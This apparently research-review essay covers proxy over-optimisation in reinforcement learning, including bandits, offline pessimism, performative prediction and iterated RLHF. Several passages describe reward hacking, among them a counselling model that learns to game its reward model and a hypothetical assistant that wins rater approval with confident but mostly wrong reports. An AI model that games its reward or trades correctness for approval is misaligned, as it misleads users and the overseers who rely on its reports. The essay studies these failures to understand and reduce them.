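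Jin and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this limit because they assume that the transition probabilities, as well as the values, are linear in the features. The features can then represent every target that arises during training. Without an assumption like this, the data must come from a distribution close to the one that the new policy produces.

### Can an agent discount what it doesn't know?

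Pessimism might seem to solve over-optimisation. An agent that knew which of its estimates were unreliable would lower them before choosing, much as Smith and Winkler's analyst shrinks uncertain estimates. A capable agent would presumably judge its own uncertainty well, and it could investigate a promising but unfamiliar option cautiously before committing to it.

Valid margins would prevent the agent from being misled by overrated options, as the objection says, but they are hard to obtain where there are no data. For an action with $n$ recorded outcomes, the agent can calculate a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For an action with none, the records are compatible with any value in the possible range. If the margin is the whole range, the agent will never prefer an untried action to a recorded one, however good the untried one is. A smaller margin requires an assumption about how untried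 actions resemble recorded ones, and that assumption can be wrong in the same places as the value estimate.

Researchers often train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that this can work, but that it depends on how the training targets are computed. Many methods compute one pessimistic target and train every network on it. In 221 of 1,000 simulated runs, this procedure added a bonus to some estimates instead of a penalty.

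The sign can change because these methods measure the networks' disagreement before passing it back through bootstrapping, which can turn a penalty at one step into a bonus at another. If each network learns from its own targets, the agent measures the disagreement after bootstrapping, so subtracting a standard deviation can never raise an estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, which uses independent networks, did much better than earlier methods on difficult maze tasks.

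More recent papers differ on how far to trust ensemble disagreement. *UNIQ* (2026) treats it as a reliable sign that an input is unlike the training data, but adds a calibration step because the scale of the disagreement varies from task to task. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ensembles often fail to separate lack of knowledge from randomness in the environment, and that lack of knowledge can persist even with a very large dataset if the policy that collected it favoured certain actions.

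In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block, then made the floor slippery. The physical prediction error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but the networks' disagreement, which should have risen too, fell by about a quarter. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs went off in 2 per cent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

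According to Khan and Šiljak, the failure occurred because the networks made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which was the only sign of the changed friction. All three networks therefore made the same mistake, and Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more diverse ensemble to help. Under normal conditions, disagreement between the networks was still a fair guide to error one step ahead. The experiment covers one simulated task, and the researchers changed the floor themselves, so the robot did not reach the new conditions by optimising.

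An agent that plans inside a learned model can also lose the warning that ensemble disagreement provides, because of its own predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied a widely used type of model that predicts long sequences of future states. The predicted sequences drifted towards regions that the training data covered well, where the ensemble's disagreement shrank even as the predictions became less accurate.

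Caution during offline training may not carry over to later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examined reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering. It reports that more conservative offline training can increase reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a proxy, once online training begins.

### Failures in unfamiliar states

Most of these remedies try to improve the value estimates. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) examines whether poor estimates are the main reason current methods fail. It also considers whether the agent turns good estimates into a poor policy, and whether the policy fails in states that the data do not contain.

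To separate the first two possibilities, they did more than 15,000 training runs across eight environments, varying how much data went into learning the values and how much into learning the policy. How they derived the policy often mattered more than how they learned the values. One common method copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. Another moves the policy towards higher values while penalising departures from the data, and it did at least as well in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walking task, the first method scored 99 and the second scored 191 with the same value estimates.

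To test the third possibility, Park and colleagues measured how far each policy's actions differed from those of a near-optimal policy in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data, and the states the policy reached when it acted. They then let the agents continue training online. In many of the six tasks, performance improved while the errors on training and held-out states stayed flat. Only the error on the states the policy reached fell, and it best predicted performance.

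A holdout of recorded states would have missed most of this improvement, just as it missed the drift of the imitation learners. Extrapolation error may still matter, because Park and colleagues trained their agents with a method that avoids estimating the values of untried actions, so they measured what still goes wrong after that remedy. Kumar and colleagues had already noted that a policy trained with CQL may reach unfamiliar states when it acts, even though its value training never uses them.

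Park and colleagues recommend collecting data from a wide range of states, even if the recorded actions are worse. They found that adding random noise to an expert's actions often made the data more useful. They also adjusted each action during use in the direction that raised its learned value. This optimises the frozen proxy harder, yet it improved results on many tasks, so the value estimates must often have contained useful information that the policy had not captured.

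*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, found a problem that better coverage does not solve. The experiments excluded tasks that might require unfamiliar states and used up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Standard methods still levelled off far below full success on long tasks, and all of them failed completely at one that involved moving eight cubes. Making the networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the tasks.

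The researchers blame errors that accumulate through bootstrapping. If each target adds an error of 0.01, a task with 4,096 steps can accumulate an error of about 41. If each target instead adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate, the same task needs only 64 successive targets, and the total error falls to 0.64. This change substantially improved results in their experiments. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

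Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of an agent's pessimism matters more than its strength for how well the agent handles new situations. They use a simulated arm that trains in four orientations and then has to work in any orientation. Rotating the whole scene does not change the task, so the correct values are the same in every orientation. They prove, for idealised networks, that even extreme pessimism need not harm generalisation if it is the same in every orientation, while mild pessimism can if it differs between orientations. An offline agent's pessimism depends on which situations the data cover, so uneven data can make the agent treat equivalent situations differently.

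## When does acting on a wrong estimate correct it?

The agents in the previous section learned from a fixed dataset, so they could not discover that an untried action was worthless. An agent that keeps learning while it acts can discover this, because it moves towards the options that its proxy overrates and finds out what they are really worth when it picks them. The change in the state distribution that makes the old test useless therefore also supplies the data for correcting the proxy.

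*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for cases where acting on a wrong estimate produces data that corrects it. The paper compares this to training a classifier on "hard negatives", examples the current model gets badly wrong. If the correction is quick and easy, over-optimising a proxy is a temporary problem.

### Two wrong beliefs

Suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 per round. The agent believes that a new option pays 0.9, but it really pays 0.3 on average. If the belief has the weight of one observation, then after $n$ trials with average results the agent's estimate is

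$$\frac{0.9 + 0.3\,n}{1+n}$$

The estimate is exactly 0.5 after two trials and 0.45 after three. The agent then returns to the familiar option, having lost 0.2 in each trial, or 0.6 in total. With a frozen proxy, it would lose 0.2 every round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds.

Now suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake and believes the new option gives a reward of 0.3 when it actually gives 0.7. A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, will never try it. The familiar option keeps giving 0.5, as expected, so the agent never gets a result that contradicts its beliefs. It loses 0.2 per round forever, even though its feedback is perfect.

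A greedy agent can fall into this error without starting from a false belief. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) cites a standard example in which the agent tries each of two options once. If the better option gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 on these first tries, the agent never goes back to the better one. If the better option gives 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0, the chance of this is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent.

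Slivkins and colleagues showed that whether a greedy agent corrects itself depends on whether there is a decoy, a false description of the options that the agent cannot rule out in advance. A decoy makes an inferior option look best but states that option's payoff correctly. In the example, "the familiar option pays 0.5 and the new one pays 0.3" is a decoy. An agent that acts on it gets 0.5 every time, as the decoy predicts. But if the agent knew that the two payoffs add up to 1.2, it could infer from a long run of 0.5s that the new option pays 0.7, and there would be no decoy.

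If there are finitely many possible descriptions and none is a decoy, the greedy agent's total loss provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each option, it has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck permanently. Decoys exist in almost all cases of several standard problems, including those where payoffs are a linear function of an option's features. Greedy agents do better when the circumstances of each choice vary a lot, because the variation leads them to try different options.

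The same failure can occur among people. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies shoppers who read earlier reviews and buy whatever looks best to them. Nobody has a reason to test a product with poor early reviews for the benefit of later shoppers. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), such failures remain fairly likely even with many initial samples, and modest optimism does not prevent them.

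### Optimism

Problems of this kind are called multi-armed bandits. In the basic version, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the subject to the design of medical trials, where doctors want to learn which drug works better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible.

The usual remedy is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent considers every environment that is plausible given its data, and acts as if it were in the most favourable one. UCB1, a simple algorithm that Seldin presents, tries each option once and then always picks the option with the highest value of

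$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2N(a)}}$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the option's average reward so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $N(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the round. The sum is an upper confidence bound, meaning that the option's true average is very probably below it.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the agent has tried one option 900 times, with an average of 0.5, and a second option 100 times, with an average of 0.3. Their upper bounds are 0.61 and 0.62, so the agent tries the second option again. If the option is better than it looked, the agent benefits. If not, the option's upper bound falls, and the agent will be slower to pick it next time.

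This limits how often the agent can make a mistake. Let $b$ be the bonus that the formula adds to the chosen option's average, and suppose that no average is off by more than its bonus. The best option's upper bound is then at least its true value, and the chosen option's upper bound is higher still. But the chosen option's upper bound is at most its own true value plus $2b$. The agent can therefore pick an option that is worse by $\Delta$ only while $\Delta \le 2b$, which means at most $6\ln T/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ rounds. Each of those choices costs $\Delta$, so

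$$\text{total regret from that option} \lesssim \frac{6\ln T}{\Delta}$$

plus a constant for the rare rounds in which an average is off by more than its bonus. With a difference of 0.2 and a million rounds, the agent makes at most about 2,070 wrong choices and loses about 414. A greedy agent that gets stuck loses about 200,000.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than logarithmically. When the options differ only slightly, the agent needs longer to tell them apart. According to *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023), the worst-case regret over all possible differences is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ options and $T$ rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that upper confidence bounds achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round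 shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

UCB1 adds a bonus to uncertain estimates, whereas the pessimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues subtracts a penalty. Which approach is right depends on whether the agent will get feedback. A frozen proxy provides none, so a bonus would lead the agent to choose the options whose estimates are most likely to be wrong, and it would never correct them. If the agent does get feedback, a penalty would stop it from testing options it underrates.

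### Are the agent's own averages reliable?

An agent that learns by acting leaves a record of its results. This record isn't a fair sample for its designers to use as a test, because the agent's early results influenced which options it tried again.

Imagine two slot machines, left and right, that each pay 1 half the time. An agent tries each once and uses a third trial on whichever did better, choosing the left one if they tie. The left machine's average then depends on the first two results:

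| First results | Probability | Another trial of the left machine? | Left machine's final average, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays 1 | 1/2 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Both pay 0 | 1/4 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Left pays 0, right pays 1 | 1/4 | No | 0 |

Overall, the left machine's expected average is 0.44, below its true value of 0.5. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this downward bias occurs under a broad class of rules that favour options with high averages, including the greedy rule and upper confidence bounds. An option with lucky early results gets more trials, which bring its average back towards the true value, while one with unlucky early results gets fewer, so its average stays too low. In one simulation with two options, the greedy rule's averages were still about 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds.

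It might seem to follow that an agent's records are a cautious guide to its performance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call that message misleading for practitioners, because the proof covers only an option and a stopping time that someone fixed in advance. They separate three effects:

- Sampling an option more often when it does well makes its average too low.
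- Stopping the experiment sooner when an option does well makes its average too high. If an analyst keeps playing a fair machine until it first pays out, its average is 0.69 in expectation instead of 0.5.
- Choosing which option to report because it did well also makes the average too high, as in the optimizer's curse.

In practice the effects often occur together. Shin and colleagues examined lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best option, stops when it has tried one option far more often than the rest, and reports that option. They proved that the reported option's average is always too high in expectation. It was an open question whether this also holds for other algorithms of this type. Nie and colleagues had already noted that the best-looking option's average is probably too high, so the two papers disagree less than Shin and colleagues' criticism suggests. For designers, the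 average of the option the agent finally chooses matters most, and it can easily be too high.

Nie and colleagues describe a simple correction in which designers draw two results each time the agent picks an option. The agent learns from one, and the designers use the other only for measurement. The second results form a holdout set that covers whichever options the agent picks. This removes the bias, but it leaves the agent only half the data to learn from.

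### Long tasks

The advantage of acting over watching grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent has to pass 20 doors in a row, each with two handles. The wrong handle leads to a dead end, and only the last door leads to a reward. If someone gathers data by choosing handles at random, about one run in a million gets through. An agent that learns as it goes can repeat the handles it knows to be right and test the next one. It learns one more correct handle from each failure, so it needs at most 21 runs.

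Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version. With $A$ actions, $S$ states and a horizon of $H$, learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can require on the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, even if the designers choose the best possible policy for gathering data in advance. For an agent that can adapt its data gathering, the number grows only polynomially. With a single decision, as in a bandit problem, active and passive data are about equally useful.

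Acting on a value estimate doesn't always improve it. In a bandit problem, the agent compares its estimate with an actual reward. With bootstrapping, the target also depends on the agent's estimate for the next state. If that estimate is wrong, visiting the earlier state more often only moves its estimate closer to a wrong value.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small task in which the agent starts every run at the root of a tree and gets a reward only at the end of a branch. It rarely reaches any given endpoint, so the estimates that cause the errors are corrected least. Because the states share a neural network, correcting one value can also spoil others. They prove that in some tasks of this kind, the number of training rounds grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even when the training data include every possible step. Their remedy gives more weight to steps whose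 targets are likely to be accurate. On several robotic tasks, its final success rate was 50 per cent higher than that of a standard method.

### One agent acts, another watches

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other was carried along and saw the same things. Only the kittens that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this experiment for artificial agents, extending the comparison that Fujimoto and colleagues had made with a simulated robot.

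In one experiment, pairs of agents trained on 57 Atari games. Both agents in a pair had the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, and they trained on the same data in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights and in which of them chose the actions. The active agent learned to play, while the passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average.

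The data contain many examples of the actions the active agent prefers, and both networks tend to agree about those. They disagree about actions the active agent rarely takes. If the active agent overrates one of these, it tries the action and learns the result. But if the passive agent overrates a different one, neither agent tries it during training, and the error appears only when the passive agent has to play.

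The passive agent fails mainly because a flexible network extrapolates badly when its training data lack the relevant actions. Bootstrapping makes the problem worse, because it can spread one overrated action's value to many other states. Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much bootstrapping matters by giving the passive agent the same training targets as the active one. The inflated values disappeared, but the gap in performance shrank only slightly, and the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games.

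A stricter version of the experiment started with a trained agent and a copy of it with the same weights. The original kept playing without further training, while the copy continued to train on the resulting data. Although the copy started out playing just as well as the original and was learning from the same policy it began with, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The copy's performance also collapsed when ordinary regression replaced Q-learning, training the copy to predict the total rewards that followed each recorded action. Its prediction error on the original's behaviour fell during this training, so a test on that behaviour would have shown improvement while the copy was losing its ability to play.

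When 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent it disappeared. Training for longer on the other agent's data widened the gap.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something strongly restrains the network. That exception matters because their agents used none of the pessimistic methods designed for offline learning. The gap between the active and passive agents also disappeared when the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network.

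### The same test with a learned world model

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with DreamerV3, a quite different algorithm. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and trains its policy entirely on the model's predictions. The policy can therefore exploit an error in the model. An active agent that does so soon visits the place where the model is wrong and collects data there.

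The experiments compared three agents on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, object handling and simple games. The active agent collected its own data, a second agent received the same data in the same order, and a passive agent had all of it from the start. The other two agents generally did worse than the active one, although the passive agent learned faster in some tasks. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Half the places on its route appeared at least 650 times in the training data, compared with about 55 times for the passive agent's route.

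Recordings of skilled behaviour alone made the problem worse, because they covered a narrower range of states. Data from an agent that deliberately explored often helped, though on some hard tasks pure exploration produced too little experience relevant to the goal.

Chen and colleagues then let the passive agent collect some data itself. Adding 10 per cent on a fixed schedule restored its performance, but adding only 1 per cent made training less stable in some tasks than adding none. They also tried an adaptive rule. Every 5,000 steps, the agent performed the task four times, and the researchers compared the world model's error on those runs with its error on the stored data. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the agent collected 2,000 more steps for training. This rule achieved similar performance with new data averaging 5.67 per cent of the original dataset, ranging from none in two tasks to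 about 20 per cent in another.

The figure of about 6 per cent understates how much the agent has to act because it leaves out the four test runs at each check, which the researchers used only for measurement. In tasks with 500 steps per run, 200 checks require 400,000 steps, many times more than the agent added to its training data. Chen and colleagues suggest checking less often and leave a fully offline trigger to future work.

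The check compares predictions with what actually happened, which gives it an advantage over the ensemble disagreement that failed in Khan and Šiljak's experiment. But it can also miss failures. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the passive agent played badly while its world model's average error stayed low. Chen and colleagues suggest that little error could build up because the game returned the agent to a familiar starting position as soon as a car hit it.

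### What self-correction requires

In these experiments, agents received feedback on the true objective from the game or simulator, usually without much delay, and could start again after failing. The active agents also tried some actions that did not look best. The two-option example shows what happens when such conditions do not hold. The table covers 1,000 rounds and assumes that every trial gives exactly the option's average reward. Except in the last row, the agent believes that the new option's average reward is 0.9, when it is actually 0.3.

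| Situation | Rounds spent on the worse option | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees each true payoff at once | 3 | 0.6 |
| Each payoff arrives 100 rounds late | 103 | 20.6 |
| The initial belief has the weight of 100 observations | 201 | 40.2 |
| The agent sees only the proxy's score of 0.9 | 1,000 | 200 |
| The new option pays 0.7, but a greedy agent believes it pays 0.3 | 1,000 | 200 |

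More experience does not help an agent correct the proxy's errors if it sees only the proxy's score, as when it is trained against a frozen reward model. The experiments with games therefore show that acting can correct an agent's estimates of a score, but they do not show whether the score is the right one.

Delay matters because the agent keeps acting on its old estimate until the results arrive. When designers retrain a deployed system on its own results, the system has already made its mistakes before each round of retraining.

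The agent must also survive the trials that correct it. In the task with 20 doors, it may reach 20 dead ends before it succeeds, which is harmless only if it can start again after each one. Some mistakes are permanent, and others are too rare to show up in a few trials. Suppose the new option pays 0.9 in every round but also causes a loss of 600 once in 1,000 rounds on average. Its true value is still 0.3, but the agent will now probably see hundreds of good results before the first bad one, and it has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no loss in its first 1,000 trials. If it cannot recover from a loss of 600, it cannot use the result that corrects its estimate.

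## Is it enough to keep retraining on what the agent does?

The agents in the last section learned as they acted. Developers of deployed systems more often work in rounds. They release a fixed model, record what happens, train a new version on the records and release that. Each round updates the data to reflect the model's own behaviour, so the mismatch between test and use might shrink until it no longer matters.

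### Stable models and optimal models

Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed this loop in 2020. They called it performative prediction, because putting a model to use changes the data it has to predict, as in Seldin's example of rerouted network traffic. Write $\theta$ for the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from using it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a case $z$. An optimal model minimises the loss it will actually have in use:

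$$\theta_{O} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The second definition involves comparing alternatives on the same data. Retraining makes the same kind of comparison, because its records all come from the model in use. Once it reaches a stable model, it stops, even if another model would have produced better data.

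Suppose a clinic uses a model to set the standard dose of a painkiller, and patients build up tolerance. At a dose of $\theta$ milligrams, they come to need $10 + 0.8\,\theta$ milligrams. The loss is the squared gap between dose and need, plus 4 for every milligram of need, because tolerance is itself harmful. Each retraining sets the dose to what patients currently need.

| Retraining round | Dose | Dose that patients come to need | Loss |
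|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 140 |
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 136 |
| 2 | 18 | 24.4 | 139 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 29.5 | 144 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 45.7 | 184 |
| Limit | 50 | 50 | 200 |

Retraining reaches the optimal dose of 10 in the first round and then moves away from it. At the stable dose of 50, the model fits its patients perfectly and no test on their records would show that a different dose is better, but the loss is higher than with no drug. If each milligram raised the need by 1.2 instead of 0.8, the doses would grow without limit, starting with 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7.

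Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining converges. Let $s$ be the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that the distribution can move when $\theta$ changes by one unit. Let $c$ be the minimum curvature of the loss in $\theta$, and $b$ the fastest rate at which its slope in $\theta$ changes as the data or the model change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$s < \frac{c}{b}$$

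Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $sb/c$. In the painkiller example, $b$ and $c$ are both 2, so the factor equals $s$, which is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The stable model is also provably close to the optimal one if the data respond weakly enough to the model or the loss depends only weakly on the data. In the example, the loss rises steeply with tolerance, so the two models are far apart.

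Neural networks do not meet the curvature condition because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the network's predictions rather than its parameters, but its goal is still a stable model rather than an optimal one. Accuracy also does not guarantee that a model is valuable. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from those outcomes.

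Chatbots can change their data by influencing what users ask. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 90 per cent of easy requests and 50 per cent of hard ones, and users send equal numbers of each, so its overall success rate is 70 per cent. If users learn to send four easy requests for every hard one, the rate rises to 82 per cent, although the chatbot has not improved at either kind. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes this as a form of reward hacking that can occur in live tests, and notes that whether it is undesirable depends on how much the company values each kind of success. Keeping the requests fixed does not fully solve the problem, because users may need time to discover what a better model can do.

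### Refreshing the reward model

Language-model developers use the same loop to repair reward models. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well on it. In the iterated version, raters then compare answers from the updated language model, and developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons before training the language model further.

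*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. A large reward model replaced the human raters, so the researchers could measure the true objective exactly. In each round, the large model judged answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those judgements, then trained the policy against the smaller model for 6,000 steps.

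In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the base policy had true scores below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at that distance if training restarted from the base policy each round. But most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and every version still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. DAgger similarly keeps all its earlier data. Restarting the policy each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, retraining the reward model did not undo what the policy had learned from the old one. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in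 the policy's answers.

New labels are expensive, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tests a method that needs none. It treats over-optimisation as covariate shift and retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, using importance weights calculated from the original and current policies' probabilities. Retraining after every 100,000 training samples raised a small summarising model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent. More frequent retraining did worse, perhaps because it also resets a second network each time, and that network needs time to become accurate.

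The weighting probably accounts for less than half of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the base policy. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. To keep the weights from varying too much, they also had to flatten them so severely that a density ratio of a million became about 1.014.

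Retraining may only change which flaws the policy exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling model trained against a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising over 200 steps, but the counselling model's score on an outside benchmark of support conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60 per cent of its replies began with "Okay".

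The researchers then added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000 to target the faults they had found, retrained the reward model and repeated the run. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and most of the faults were new. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. The researchers built the new comparisons by pairing answers that had a listed fault with answers that had none. Psychologists did not judge these pairs, so the experiment did not test fresh human feedback.

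More frequent correction worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies and wrote penalties for faults that the reward model seemed to favour. Another model applied the penalties to every reply. The benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Language models also scored the benchmark, so the measured improvement depends on their judgement, but a second judge ranked the two methods the same way.

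A repaired proxy may also become unreliable when it is optimised more than it was during the repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that policies trained from scratch on repaired proxies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. But in the blood-sugar task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

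Retraining can even reinforce the errors it is supposed to remove. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls this failure alignment collapse. The policy optimises the current reward model as if that model were fixed, but the policy's answers become training data for the next one. In the paper's small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective.

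Gauthier and colleagues' remedy lowers an answer's score more if the reward model overrates it and if the answer would strongly affect the next retraining. On 817 questions, a judge preferred the corrected model to the standard one 63 per cent of the time, excluding ties. But this correction required the true preferences. When they instead estimated the overrating from how the reward model's predictions had changed between versions, the figure was 55 per cent, and nearly half the comparisons were ties.

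### Do fresh comparisons explain the gains?

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons between answers, which can come from a fixed dataset or from the model's latest output. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why the latest output should work better. After one round of training, the model is closer to the best policy, so its answers cover more of that policy's behaviour and the next comparisons are more informative.

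Let $C$ measure how poorly, in the worst case, a policy within a given distance of the best one can cover the best one's behaviour. Leaving out constants, the amount of data required for an error of $\varepsilon$ is

$$C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)\ \text{ with fresh comparisons, and at least }\ C/\varepsilon^2\ \text{ without}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factors after $C$ are 4.6 and 10,000. The advantage was smaller in practice. Training a Llama model on three rounds of fresh comparisons raised its win rate on a chat benchmark from 32.0 to 45.4 per cent, while three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3 per cent.

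Coverage may not be the main reason for such gaps. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which online and offline methods both over-optimised, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference between the two. Even fresh data reveal ranking errors only among answers the model produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. A good answer that the model almost never gives stays untested, like the better option that a greedy agent never tries.

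### Low-stakes decisions

In several of these experiments, some over-optimisation remained after retraining. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system's mistakes do little harm before retraining corrects them, as long as no small group of decisions matters much. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

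To make this precise, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output $y$ at decision $t$ and an aligned model, one that pursues the true objective, makes every later decision. Let $\rho$ be the most that $U_t$ can differ between two outputs, and let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can affect the model. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to fall short of an aligned model by no more than the order of

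$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

If $\rho = 1$, $k = 10$ and we ignore the constant, the shortfall per decision is 0.1 over 10,000 decisions and 0.01 over a million.

The argument splits the total shortfall into the cost of each separate decision. Write $y_t$ for the system's output and $y_t^*$ for what an aligned model would have done in the same situation. Because $U_t$ assumes aligned behaviour afterwards, $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$ equals $U_t(y_t)$. The intermediate terms cancel, and

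$$\text{total shortfall} = \sum_t \left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right]$$

This is regret in the sense of online learning theory, which also supplied the proof for DAgger. Regret bounds hold however the data change, so the developers don't have to anticipate the distribution shift. When the inputs change, the system makes mistakes for a while, the developers retrain it, and the mistakes do little harm. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, $\rho$ is as large as the total at stake and the bound is useless. The low-stakes assumption also rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources.

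The argument avoids the problem in the painkiller example because $U_t$ includes every later effect of a decision, so a clinic that scored each dose by $U_t$ would count the tolerance the dose causes. But the clinic would have to know those later effects when it retrained the model, and records of how well the dose suits current patients do not include them.

The $\sqrt{T}$ bound for standard training methods also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Christiano answers that a fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, since imperfect training would hold back an aligned model too. He presents this as a heuristic argument and says he would revise it if experiments contradicted it. The policy that failed to recover after over-optimising in Wolf and colleagues' simulation gives some reason for doubt, although it was trained on a refreshed proxy, not the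 exact objective.

The larger gap is that the argument assumes a correct objective. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, partly because some consequences take years to appear. He studies the low-stakes case because finding a good objective is the main difficulty that remains there.

### Approval of work that raters cannot check

Retraining brings a proxy closer to the feedback, which helps only if the feedback reflects the true objective. Suppose an AI assistant writes research reports in either a careful or a confident style. Raters approve 70 per cent of the careful reports and 80 per cent of the confident ones. But 70 per cent of the careful reports are correct, compared with only 30 per cent of the confident ones, and the raters have no way to check which are correct.

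At first, the reward model underestimates approval of the confident style at 60 per cent, so the assistant seldom uses it. Fresh ratings correct the estimate to 80 per cent, and the assistant switches. The reward model is now accurate on the assistant's own reports, and a new holdout of ratings would confirm it. But the share of correct reports has fallen from 70 to 30 per cent. The assistant has no regret when measured by approval, but it loses 0.4 per report when measured by correctness, or 4,000 over 10,000 reports. This loss grows in proportion to $T$, and further retraining on the same kind of ratings will not reduce it.

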